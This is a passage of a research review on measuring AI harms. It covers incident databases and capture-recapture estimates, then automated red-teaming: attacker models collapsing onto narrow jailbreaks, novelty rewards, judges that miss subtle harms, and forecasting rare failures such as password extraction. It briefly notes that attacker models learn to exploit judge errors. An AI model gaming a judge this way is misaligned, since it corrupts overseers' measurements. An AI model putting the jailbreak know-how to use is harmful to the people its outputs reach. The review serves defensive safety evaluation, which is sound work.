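The incident count rose sixfold while the estimated risk per conversation fell by almost half, so a trend in incidents can differ greatly from a trend in risk. The estimates are rough, because other chatbots may behave differently from ChatGPT. Allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 59% chance that risk per conversation fell as use grew, and a 10% chance that it rose. A bad response may not injure anyone, so the table isn't evidence that the database missed millions of injuries.

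Recent counts are incomplete as well. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the date in the database with the date the harm began, for incidents where they knew both. The database date was a median of 117 days later, and for a quarter of incidents it was at least 485 days later. A model trained on these records would receive data late on any threat that changes every few months. The true delays may be longer, since the calculation leaves out harms with no clear starting date.

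### From a gap in the record to a low score

Some tools already use such records to select which risks people see. RiskLens ranks recorded incidents for product teams, and *RiskRAG* (Rao et al., 2025) describes a tool that draws partly on AIID to help developers identify the risks of their models. A tool that can only retrieve incidents from its collection can't show a team an incident that nobody recorded.

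The claim that a prioritizer trained on these databases would underestimate the missing harms is an inference from how the records are created and how models treat missing labels in other fields. The studies of AIID and the OECD's monitor examine the records and don't measure any model's scores.

Developers could test the inference with incidents from a source that doesn't depend on the news, such as a company's internal log. They would train a model on AIID, have it score the company's incidents, and check whether those that never became public score lower than equally harmful ones that did. The test would also need harmless cases.

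### Reporting laws and near misses

Mandatory reporting could reveal some of the incidents inside companies that databases miss. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

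Mengesha and colleagues say that both laws apply to only a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events. A false police tip that went to spam might not qualify. A reporting deadline also doesn't help while a company is unaware of an incident. Neither law requires the reports to be made public, so regulators could learn a lot while the public databases, and any models trained on them, stayed the same.

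McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, because they have decades of experience sharing information about software flaws and the politics are easier. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define a wider range of incidents and create a path to federal reporting. Starting with security seems sensible, but it would make the record more lopsided for a while, with better data on attacks and no better data on harms such as biased credit scores.

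Near-miss reporting would add events that could have caused harm but didn't. Its main advantage is larger counts, which make changes easier to detect. Suppose one in 50 dangerous mistakes by an AI agent causes harm, and a company records 4 harms and about 200 near misses in a year. Chance makes the count of harms uncertain by about 50%, but the count of near misses by only about 7%. If the mistakes became twice as common, the increase would be clear from the near misses, while a rise from 4 harms to 8 could easily be chance. The company would still need to know how often each kind of mistake causes harm before it could use near misses to rank threats.

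Aviation shows how complete incident reporting can be in a mature system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft enter the US aviation agency's records. The reports come through at least 11 systems, and the agency has at least eight voluntary reporting programs for groups including pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. Reports from air traffic staff made up 7% of the wildlife records and added information to another 7%.

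AI companies could also collect reports through several channels, since users, engineers and the businesses that deploy a model see different failures. They are unlikely to match the 91%, because a bird strike is a distinct event that trained staff can recognize, whereas someone wrongly rejected by a scoring system may not know that AI was involved. Slow harms may have no identifiable near miss. Wei and Heim also warn that people may not voluntarily report to an agency that can fine them, so learning from mistakes and punishing them may require separate systems.

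### Estimating unrecorded harms from overlap

When two databases cover the same kind of harm, their overlap can help estimate how many incidents both have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one database has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 60 appear in both. The first database therefore contains 60 of the second one's 150 incidents, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 200 / 0.4 = 500. The general formula is

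estimated total = (incidents in the first × incidents in the second) / incidents in both

The two databases contain 290 different incidents between them, so the estimate implies that 210 are missing from both.

The calculation assumes that both databases cover the same harms over the same period, and that an analyst can tell when two entries describe the same incident. It also assumes that appearing in one database does not make an incident more likely to appear in the other, and that no incidents are easier than others for both databases to find.

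AI incidents are hard to match across databases because the databases use different titles and dates and sometimes split or merge events. If the analyst recognized only 40 of the 60 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 500 to 750.

The assumption of independence is an even bigger problem. Mengesha and colleagues think that AIID and the OECD's monitor probably share many sources, so a widely covered story is likely to reach both. If this raised the overlap to 100, the estimate would fall to 300 and only 50 incidents would seem to be missing. When one database copies another, the overlap is useless for estimating how many incidents are missing. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) abandoned such an estimate for aviation accidents because the corpus already included the two lists meant for comparison. Statistical models can allow for some dependence between separate lists, but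 not for one list containing another.

The last assumption matters most for neglected harms. In a hypothetical case, 300 conspicuous harms each have a 60% chance of entering each of two databases, and 1,200 quiet ones each have a 5% chance. The databases record harms independently.

| | Conspicuous | Quiet | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of harms | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| In the first database | 180 | 60 | 240 |
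| In the second database | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| In both | 108 | 3 | 111 |
| Estimated total | 300 | 1,200 | 519 |

An analyst who pooled all the harms would estimate a total of 519, about a third of the true number, and would conclude that the databases had missed about 150 harms when they had missed 1,131. Almost all the harms that appear in both databases are conspicuous, so pooling makes both databases look far more complete than they are. Separate estimates for the two kinds of harm are right on average, but the estimate for quiet harms is based on only three incidents that appear in both databases. It would be 3,600 with one shared incident and 600 with six.

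Even careful applications of this method leave a wide range of estimates. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) used a more elaborate version that allows for differences between incidents. It estimated that about 6,200 to 15,700 deaths were missing from the records, and warned that the sources might still be partly dependent on each other.

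The method may work better inside a company, where different systems log the same AI agents. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for using it on incomplete logs, though its data are synthetic. For public databases, published totals often aren't enough to apply the method. For example, Jiao and colleagues took 1,143 child-related incidents from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID, but these counts exclude duplicates, so they don't show how many incidents appeared in more than one database.

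Comparing databases cannot produce an estimate of a harm that none of them records. For harms that are too private or diffuse for individual reports, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. OpenAI's figure on conversations about suicide is an example of such company data. As of May 2026, Google had not released a comparable figure for Gemini, the second most widely used chatbot.

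## Does automated red-teaming reach unusual failures?

Red-teamers deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave, so they can find failures before anyone has been harmed and reported it. In automated red-teaming, a second AI system searches for these failures. This could fill some gaps in incident databases, since a test can cover private conversations and undramatic failures as easily as newsworthy ones. But an attacker model that learns from its own successes works much like a learned risk prioritizer. It has a limited number of attempts, and training directs them toward the kinds of input that worked before.

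### Why a reward for success leads to repetition

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) describes the basic loop. An attacker model writes an input, the target model replies, and a judge model scores how harmful the reply is. With reinforcement learning, the attacker receives a reward based on that score, and training makes the rewarded kinds of input more likely.

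Suppose attempts to cause failure A succeed 80% of the time and attempts to cause failure B succeed 5% of the time. An attacker that divides 1,000 attempts equally between them will cause about 400 A failures and 25 B failures, for a success rate of 42.5%. If it drops B, its success rate rises to 80%. The developers get 375 more failures, but they already knew about A and now have no examples of B.

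The shift can be fast. If each round trains the attacker to imitate its successful attempts from the previous round, the ratio of A attempts to B attempts grows sixteenfold every round. Starting from an even split, A's share reaches 94% after one round and 99.6% after two. Even if 99% of the first attempts targeted B, A's share would be about 98% after three rounds.

An automated red-teaming model may never learn to find very rare failures. GRPO, a popular training method, compares a group of attempts at the same goal and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If no attempt in the group succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. With 16 attempts per group, this happens 44% of the time when each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and 85% of the time when each has a 1% chance.

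### Evidence that attackers narrow

Perez and colleagues were the first to report this collapse, in tests on a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. An attacker model without special training wrote 500,000 questions, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to over 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word. The training already penalized the attacker for straying from the original model's way of writing, and the collapse occurred at the weakest setting of that penalty.

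A year later, *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) described a similar pattern within conversations. The attacker tended to switch to an easier topic when attacks on the current one seldom succeeded. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that attackers trained with GRPO tended to settle on a few ways of framing their requests.

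In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured the narrowing during training. In each of three runs, an attacker with 14 billion parameters trained against a smaller model and was rewarded only for successful attacks. After each of 24 updates, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals. Tava converted the attacks into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and averaged the distance between attacks for the same goal.

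| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the first try, before and after | 4% → 73% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 81% |
| Share of the original spread that remained | 64% | 60% | 62% |
| Share of final successes from the largest family of attacks | 79% | 63% | 32% |

The spread shrank by about the same amount in all three runs. The first two ended with one family dominant, but the third ended with successes divided among several. Across all three runs, the largest family supplied 65% of successes before training, and a different family supplied 63% at the end. The 65% figure is based on only 20 successes, and software assigned the families. Still, the experiment is better evidence that the attacks became more alike than that they fell into fewer families.

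Part of the loss of spread came from longer attacks, which tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, 67–72% of the spread remained. In two runs the spread rose to 141% and 166% of its starting value before it fell, so an early check would have suggested that training was making the attacks more varied.

Narrow attacks matter because developers train models to resist the attacks they find. *AutoPI* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding training attacks that clustered on two templates raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a defender alongside their attacker, which cut the success rate of attacks on one benchmark from 18.8% to 4.7%. On a set of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse) in a different style, the rate fell only from 39.3% to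 24.0%. They suggest that the attacker's narrowness may explain the smaller drop. Another training method reduced the second rate to 10.3%, so better protection was possible, but the two methods differed in more than the variety of their attacks.

### Success, variety and coverage

A red team can report its success rate, the variety of its attacks, or its coverage, meaning the share of failure types it found. The first two can improve while coverage gets worse. Suppose a chatbot has ten types of failure and an attacker gets these results:

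| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 4% | 60% |
| Average difference in wording between two successful attacks (0 to 1) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Failure types found | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

This attacker has learned to phrase the same few attacks in many ways. A developer who saw only the first two rows would think the testing had become more thorough.

Most research on red-teaming reports the success rate of attacks. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming, of which 66 gave a success rate and 11 measured the diversity of attacks.

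Success rates can also differ just because testers count differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a published comparison that allowed one method 392 responses per prompt and the other only one. The first method's success rate was 89% and the second's was 31%. These rates are weak evidence of which method is better, because even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed about 98% of the time.

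Reporting both kinds of rate is more informative. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), attempts rarely succeeded in areas such as cyberattacks and influence operations, but a persistent search could still find at least one successful attack in most scenarios. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes measuring union coverage, the share of test prompts on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds. If two variants each succeed on 40 of 100 prompts, their union coverage is 40% if the prompts are the same and 80% if none overlap.

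Union coverage is closer to what a developer needs, but it counts prompts rather than types of failure. A variant could succeed on 80 prompts that all exploit the same weakness.

### Paying for novelty

A natural remedy is to reward the attacker for being different as well as successful. The system stores past attacks, measures how similar each new one is to them, and adds a bonus for dissimilarity:

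reward = success + w × novelty

Here success is 1 or 0, novelty ranges from 0 to 1, and w sets the size of the bonus. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) and *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) both use rewards of this general kind.

The right size for the bonus is hard to find. Suppose attacks aimed at A have become so familiar that their novelty is 0.1, while attacks aimed at B have a novelty of 0.9. The average reward is then 0.8 + 0.1w for an attempt at A and 0.05 + 0.9w for an attempt at B. B has the higher average reward once w is above about 0.94, but at that level a failed attempt at B gets almost as much reward as an average attempt at A, so the attacker can get high rewards by writing strange inputs that cause no failure.

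Giving the bonus only to successful attacks closes that loophole. But A's reward is then 0.8 × (1 + 0.1w) and B's is 0.05 × (1 + 0.9w), so A's is higher however large the bonus is. A large enough bonus would favor B only if A's novelty were below about 0.06.

Novelty rewards seem useful but unreliable. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that rewarding the attacker for differing from a set of reference attacks slightly lowered success on the kinds of goal used in training, but raised success on other kinds and made the successful attacks more varied. With some settings, including the ones that had worked best without this reward, training broke down and the attacker rarely succeeded.

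The bonus also has to reward the right kind of difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that keep the attacker's wording varied. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other kept the wording's variety stable but didn't change the dominant strategy. They conclude that the reward probably has to measure how new a strategy is. The uncertainty bonus for tax audits had a similar weakness, because it responded to variation that more audits could not explain.

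### Keeping the best attack of each kind

Quality-diversity search avoids making different kinds of attack compete. Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, describes its aim as an archive of solutions that are each good and collectively diverse. In the best-known version, MAP-Elites, testers choose a few features of an attack, such as its style and length, and divide them into a grid of cells. The program then repeats four steps:

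1. Pick an attack from the archive and change it.
2. Send the new attack to the target and score the reply.
3. Find the cell that matches the new attack's features.
4. Store the attack there if the cell is empty or its current occupant has a lower score.

If A and B belong to different cells, an attack that causes B stays in the archive however many better-scoring attacks cause A.

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) tested this method on four models with a grid of 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six text encodings and six length ranges. The search filled 36 cells (16.7%) and stopped making much progress after about 20 of its 30 rounds. The other 180 cells might be impossible to fill, or the search might not have reached them.

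The archive keeps the best attack in each cell even if the target resisted it, so a filled cell isn't necessarily a failure either. For one model, no cell contained a successful attack. All the attacks also carried the same generic request, so the grid measures coverage of attack styles, not harms.

*AutoRedClaw* (2026) tests AI agents on nine categories of risk and twelve attack strategies, which make 108 combinations. Its first 500 successful attacks included every category and every strategy. They covered more than 95 combinations when the attack came from the agent's internal state and more than 65 when it came from the agent's surroundings. This is wide coverage of the listed combinations, but it is not evidence about risks outside the nine categories. A combination also counts as covered after one successful attack, even if it contains several different weaknesses.

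Some newer methods don't use a fixed grid. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups attacks by how similar their texts are, so groups can form that nobody planned. Desell reports that preserving separate groups improved coverage without reducing the highest toxicity found. But grouping by text similarity may separate two phrasings of the same attack, or combine two similar-looking attacks that expose different weaknesses.

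### Many answers to one question

Varying the input isn't the only way to find unusual failures. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. If the chance of a harmful answer is ρ, the chance of seeing at least one in N independent answers is

1 − (1 − ρ)^N

With ρ at 0.1%, that is 1.6% for 16 answers and 64% for 1,024.

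Most of those 1,024 answers would be near-identical refusals. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, March 2026) proposes a method that needs less computation. It generates 1,024 short beginnings, keeps a smaller set that are fluent and differ in meaning, extends those, and repeats until 16 or 64 complete answers remain. The selection step deliberately doesn't use a judge of harm, because the search could then miss the same failures as the judge.

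They tested four open models on 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks. The table shows the average share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer.

| Method | 16 complete answers | 64 complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Varied selection | 83% | 96% |
| Ordinary random sampling | 45% | 70% |
| Diverse beam search, an older method | 43% | 61% |

Ordinary sampling with all 1,024 answers also reached about 96%. The new method therefore found nearly everything that ordinary sampling did, with 8–29% of the computation.

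The table compares the two methods at equal numbers of complete answers, but the new method generates more text to produce them. Under its published settings, it generates as much text for 16 complete answers as ordinary sampling would for about 184, so its advantage would be smaller if both methods had the same computing budget. Comparing equal numbers of complete answers makes sense if people have to read them all.

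The extra variety seems useful in practice. On one of the models, the new method's unsafe answers were more varied than those from either alternative on all nine measures. After Hajra and colleagues trained a model to avoid the unsafe answers found by the new method, later attacks succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% after training on answers from ordinary sampling and 41% after training on answers from diverse beam search.

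However, the measures show how much the answers differ in wording and meaning, not how many types of failure they represent. The prompts all came from existing lists of harmful requests, so the method can reveal rare responses to those requests, but another method has to supply new ones.

### What the judge doesn't recognize

A wide search is useless for failures that the judge mistakes for safe behavior. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors:

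measured success rate = c × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the true success rate, c is the share of real failures the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags.

Suppose attacks cause an obvious harm 20% of the time and a subtle one equally often. The judge detects 95% of the obvious harms and 10% of the subtle ones, with no false alarms. The measured rates are then 19% and 2%, so the subtle harm appears about a tenth as common in training. If the judge never detects the subtle harm, a thousand attempts will cause 200 subtle failures and the test will record none of them. Neither a novelty bonus nor a bigger archive can correct this gap, because the test creates it.

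False alarms inflate the measured failure rate, especially for rare failures. If the true rate is 1% and the judge catches 90% of failures but flags 2% of harmless replies, the measured rate will be 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the recorded failures will be false. In an example from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, the judge gave a 99% probability of toxicity to a polite reply explaining that cats can't be friends with humans. An attacker rewarded for such replies will learn to find more of the judge's mistakes.

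Wan and colleagues showed how much judges differ by applying eight of them to the same 1,040 responses. One of the researchers also labeled every response and found 48 successful attacks. Four of the judges compare with those labels as follows:

| Judge | Successes missed, of 48 | Other responses counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
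| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

The misses were concentrated in misinformation. OpenAI Moderation has no category for it, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to requests for misinformation. For one of the two target models, the HarmBench classifier missed 16 of 26 successful attacks, and 14 of those 16 involved misinformation. Some of these misses are disagreements about what counts as harm, since a judge may reasonably treat an absurd fake news story as parody. But the HarmBench classifier also set the rewards in Tava's experiment, so it may have rewarded that attacker too little for eliciting misinformation.

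In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts reviewed 270 responses and found 26 harmful ones that the judge had passed, all involving subtle harm. The published miss rate of 9.6% is 26 divided by all 270 responses. The other published figures imply that about 195 of the responses were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of the harmful ones.

By contrast, the three reviewers in *ARES* (2026) agreed with every "safe" verdict in a sample of 100 responses. The responses judged safe were explicit refusals, which are the easiest kind to judge. The sample was also small. If half of the verdicts were "safe", finding no errors among them would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

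Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the score at which the judge flags a reply, which catches more failures but adds false alarms. That helps only if subtle harms score somewhat higher than harmless replies. Checking a random sample of the unflagged replies, as in the LinkedIn study, would show whether they do.

### Automated and human testers

The few direct comparisons suggest that automated testers find more failures for the same effort. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave automated and human testers the same number of queries to one open model. The automated system's discovery rate was 3.9 times as high, and it found 47 vulnerabilities, including 12 previously undocumented attack patterns. The search covered six threat categories chosen in advance, so this advantage may not extend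 to threats outside them.

In the study by Perez and colleagues, one setting of the trained attacker produced questions about as effective and varied as those of paid human testers. But 36% of the human testers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the automated ones, which the researchers take as a sign that the two methods concentrate on different failures. People can also recognize harms that are hard to define beforehand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from Anthropic, describes 38,961 attacks by human testers, with results ranging from offensive language to subtler, nonviolent unethical behavior.

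Expertise doesn't guarantee wider coverage, though. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) compared 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques with 500 combinations guided by experts. On the two vulnerable models, the experts found about 6 and 13 times as many attacks that worked on most requests in at least one risk area. But the two approaches' success rates were closely correlated (0.93) across ten pairings of a model with a risk area. Timm and colleagues conclude that the experts exploited the same weak points more effectively and did not uncover new ones. However, both approaches drew on the same 67 techniques, so the experts had little chance to show that they could think of something new.

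The case for human judges is stronger than the case for human attackers, at least for subtle harms. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), most practitioners considered human judgment more trustworthy than automated scoring. The study also found no agreed standards for choosing human judges. Wan and colleagues ran into one consequence when their annotator couldn't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

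None of these studies measures coverage of failures that nobody listed. Developers could test this by training a model to have, say, 20 hidden faults of different kinds, without telling the automated or human red team what they are. Some faults should be rare, and some should look harmless to the judge. If the automated team found 12 faults and the human team found 8, the overlap would also matter, since together they might have found anywhere from 12 to 20. A good score would still be weaker evidence about natural failures, which may be harder to find than the planted ones.

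## Can testing forecast failures too rare to appear in the tests?

A varied red team with a perfect judge will still miss most rare failures if it runs too few tests. Suppose one in 10,000 inputs triggers a type of failure. A test of 1,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of missing it, yet a chatbot that receives 100,000 inputs should fail this way about ten times. Developers would need about 30,000 test inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

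A test with no failures is weak evidence that a system won't fail in deployment. If none of 1,000 random inputs causes a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), or 300 failures in 100,000 uses. A developer who ranks failure types by how often they occurred in testing will give the same rank to every type with no recorded failures, even if one will occur 300 times in deployment and another will never occur.

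### What a high average can hide

Even failures that do occur in a test can be hard to see in its average score. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly. They also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The average for those five models was only 86%.

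If each of those 16 answers had an independent 97% chance of being right, the figure would be 61%. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions that it got right only sometimes. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and got the other three wrong 11 times in total. A test with one randomly chosen variant would probably have missed the problem.

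These percentages don't apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. The failures are also far more common than one in 10,000. But asking a question several times still helps developers forecast rarer failures, because it gives them an estimated probability instead of a pass or fail.

### Extending a line from the riskiest inputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the riskiest input's chance of drawing a harmful answer grows fairly regularly as the number of inputs increases. Their method has four steps:

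1. Estimate the probability p of a harmful answer for each test input.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of inputs that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of inputs in deployment. The forecast score for the riskiest input is then −(ln n + b)/a.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect a straight line, because the highest values of many distributions thin out in this way.

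Suppose a test of 1,000 inputs shows that one input in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. If p is that chance, −ln p shrinks by a third between those two points. If the straight-line trend continues, −ln p shrinks by another third each time the inputs become ten times rarer.

| One input in | −ln p | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
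| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 13% |

With one answer per input, the test would probably have found no harmful answers, since its ten riskiest inputs together have only about a 3% chance of producing one. But in 100,000 uses, the line predicts about five harmful answers from the riskiest 1% of inputs alone.

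Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 requests for each. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results from much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

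| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the riskiest input | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of inputs above a risk threshold, from 1,000 inputs | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 inputs | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line's forecasts for the riskiest input were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the average error of 1.7 must reflect some very large misses. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. This matters for whether models neglect rare threats, because a bell curve fitted to all the inputs mostly reflects ordinary ones, and here it usually underestimated the worst.

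Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each request and counted those that contained a key word. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten. However, sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 requests produces 100,000 answers, as many as the deployment in the worked example. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing this number by stopping early on requests that are clearly not among the riskiest.

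The method assumes that test inputs and deployment inputs come from the same source. That assumption would fail if attackers adapted to the model or users started using it for something new. *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, a post on a related method, adds that the regular pattern may reflect the mix of prompts in a dataset more than the model's own behavior. A forecast based on one red team's prompts might therefore not apply to another team's.

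### Why the forecast is usually too high

The low share of underestimates is partly a property of the method. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, break down the difference between the forecast and the highest score that actually occurs in deployment:

forecast − actual = rank effect + curvature effect − missing-type effect + remainder

The rank effect exists even if the true tail is perfectly straight. The highest score in a test is sometimes far above its typical value but seldom far below it, which makes the fitted line too steep on average. Schwarzer and Niekum measure the overestimate in units of the rise in the 1-in-n score when n grows by a factor of about 2.7. A line fitted to ten scores gives a forecast that is too high by an average of 0.79 units when deployment is 10 times the size of the test, 1.53 units at 100 times and 2.26 at 1,000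 times. A million simulated forecasts at each of several sizes closely matched the theory.

If the line in the worked example is correct, the riskiest of 100,000 inputs will typically have about a 16% chance of producing a harmful answer. A forecast that is too high by the average amount will put that chance at about 24%, but in a safety test it is better to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it.

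Curvature makes the forecast too high if high scores become scarce faster than a straight line implies, and too low if they become scarce more slowly.

The missing-type effect lowers the forecast, and it can outweigh the others. It occurs when a rare and severe type of failure is absent from the test but present in deployment. If the type makes up a share ε of inputs, the probability of this is roughly

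e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε))

where m is the number of test inputs and N is the number in deployment. With one input in 10,000, a test of 1,000 and a deployment of 100,000, that is about 90%.

Suppose each of those rare inputs has a 90% chance of producing a harmful answer. They would cause about nine harmful answers in deployment, beyond the five the line predicted. The forecast for the riskiest input would also be far below 90%, and the test results would show no sign of a problem. The weather models trained without strong cyclones failed in a similar way.

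Adjusting the forecast afterward can't reliably correct this. Two models may have the same ten highest test scores, and so the same forecast, even though only one has a dangerous weakness outside the test. A flat increase based on past misses would be too large for one model and too small for the other.

### Training models to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small test and a large mock deployment, and penalize the model for the squared difference between the forecast from the test and the highest scores in the mock deployment.

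A model can become predictable by failing more often. In one illustrative run, the forecast chance of a leaked password for the riskiest prompt was 35% before training, but the actual chance was 93%. After training, both were about 98%. To prevent this in their main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum blocked any training signal that would have raised the risk of an input.

In their password experiment, a small language model has a secret one-word password and instructions never to reveal it. For each password, they wrote 1,864 moderately effective prompts and used an optimization program to create six much stronger ones. A test of 44 prompts rarely includes a strong one, but a deployment of 891 includes about three on average. They trained on 33 passwords and evaluated the forecasts on seven others.

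Their second experiment uses a program that moves through an 8-by-8 grid toward a goal. About 0.15% of the grids are full of traps, and the rest have none. The 96 test grids usually include none with traps, while the 1,920 deployment grids include about three on average. Here the risk score is regret, the gap between the program's expected result and the best possible one.

The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error for the riskiest input fell. "Correction" means a simple adjustment to the forecast, learned from earlier errors.

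| Method | Password | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Correction only | under 20 | 6 |
| Ordinary training to reduce risk | under 20 | 15 |
| Ordinary training plus correction | under 20 | 26 |
| Training for predictable failures | about 60 | 14 |
| Training for predictable failures plus correction | about 75 | 52 |

A 60-fold drop in squared error means the typical error became about eight times smaller. Like ordinary training, training for predictable failures also made the password almost impossible to extract, but it changed the model's responses to unrelated prompts less than a hundredth as much. In the grid experiment, it reduced the worst regret to about 29% of its original level, compared with 38% for ordinary training.

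The effect was much weaker in a language model with 8 billion parameters than in one with 0.6 billion. The squared error fell by a factor of only 1.4, or 1.7 with correction, partly because it was smaller to begin with. This result comes from only three runs.

The bigger limitation is that training included the rare type of failure. The seven evaluation passwords were new to the model, but the strong prompts came from the same optimization program as those in training. The experiments show that developers can make a known rare failure easier to forecast, and often less severe, but don't test a type of failure that developers didn't think to include in training.

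### How real conversations differ

Schwarzer and Niekum designed both experiments to make forecasts too low. To test forecasts on natural data, they used WildChat, a collection of more than a million real ChatGPT conversations. For each of five different scores, they used samples of 5,000 conversations to forecast the highest values among 50,000. The rank effect alone would make the forecasts 0.79 units too high.

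| Score | Average forecast error, in units |
|---|---|
| Toxicity, as rated by a classifier | +2.46 |
| Length of the chatbot's reply | +1.85 |
| Average improbability of the reply's words | +0.83 |
| Chance that a reply starts with a listed offensive word | +0.35 |
| Total improbability of the reply's words | −0.66 |

Four of the five forecasts were too high on average. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute much of this to upper limits on the scores. Toxicity can't exceed 100%, for example, but a line fitted to lower values doesn't account for that limit. The forecasts of total improbability were too low on average and varied enormously. The direction of the error could also depend on how many scores they fitted the line to. Forecasts of reply length became 1.51 units too low when they used the top 500 scores instead of the top ten.

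In these data, the method overestimated extremes more often than it underestimated them. But the samples and the mock deployments both came from WildChat, so a threat absent from WildChat could not have made any forecast look too low.

### Making failures common on purpose

Red-teaming can find rare failures directly, but as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, an input that causes a failure doesn't establish how often the failure happens. Importance sampling estimates that frequency. Testers draw answers from a modified model that misbehaves often, then give each harmful answer a weight of

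probability under the original model / probability under the modified model

Inverse-probability weighting uses the same principle to correct for uneven audits. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in a million tries, and the modified model gives it once in ten. In 1,000 answers from the modified model, about 100 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/100,000. Their weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 answers gives the original model's rate of one in a million. Testers sampling the original model directly would need about 3 million answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

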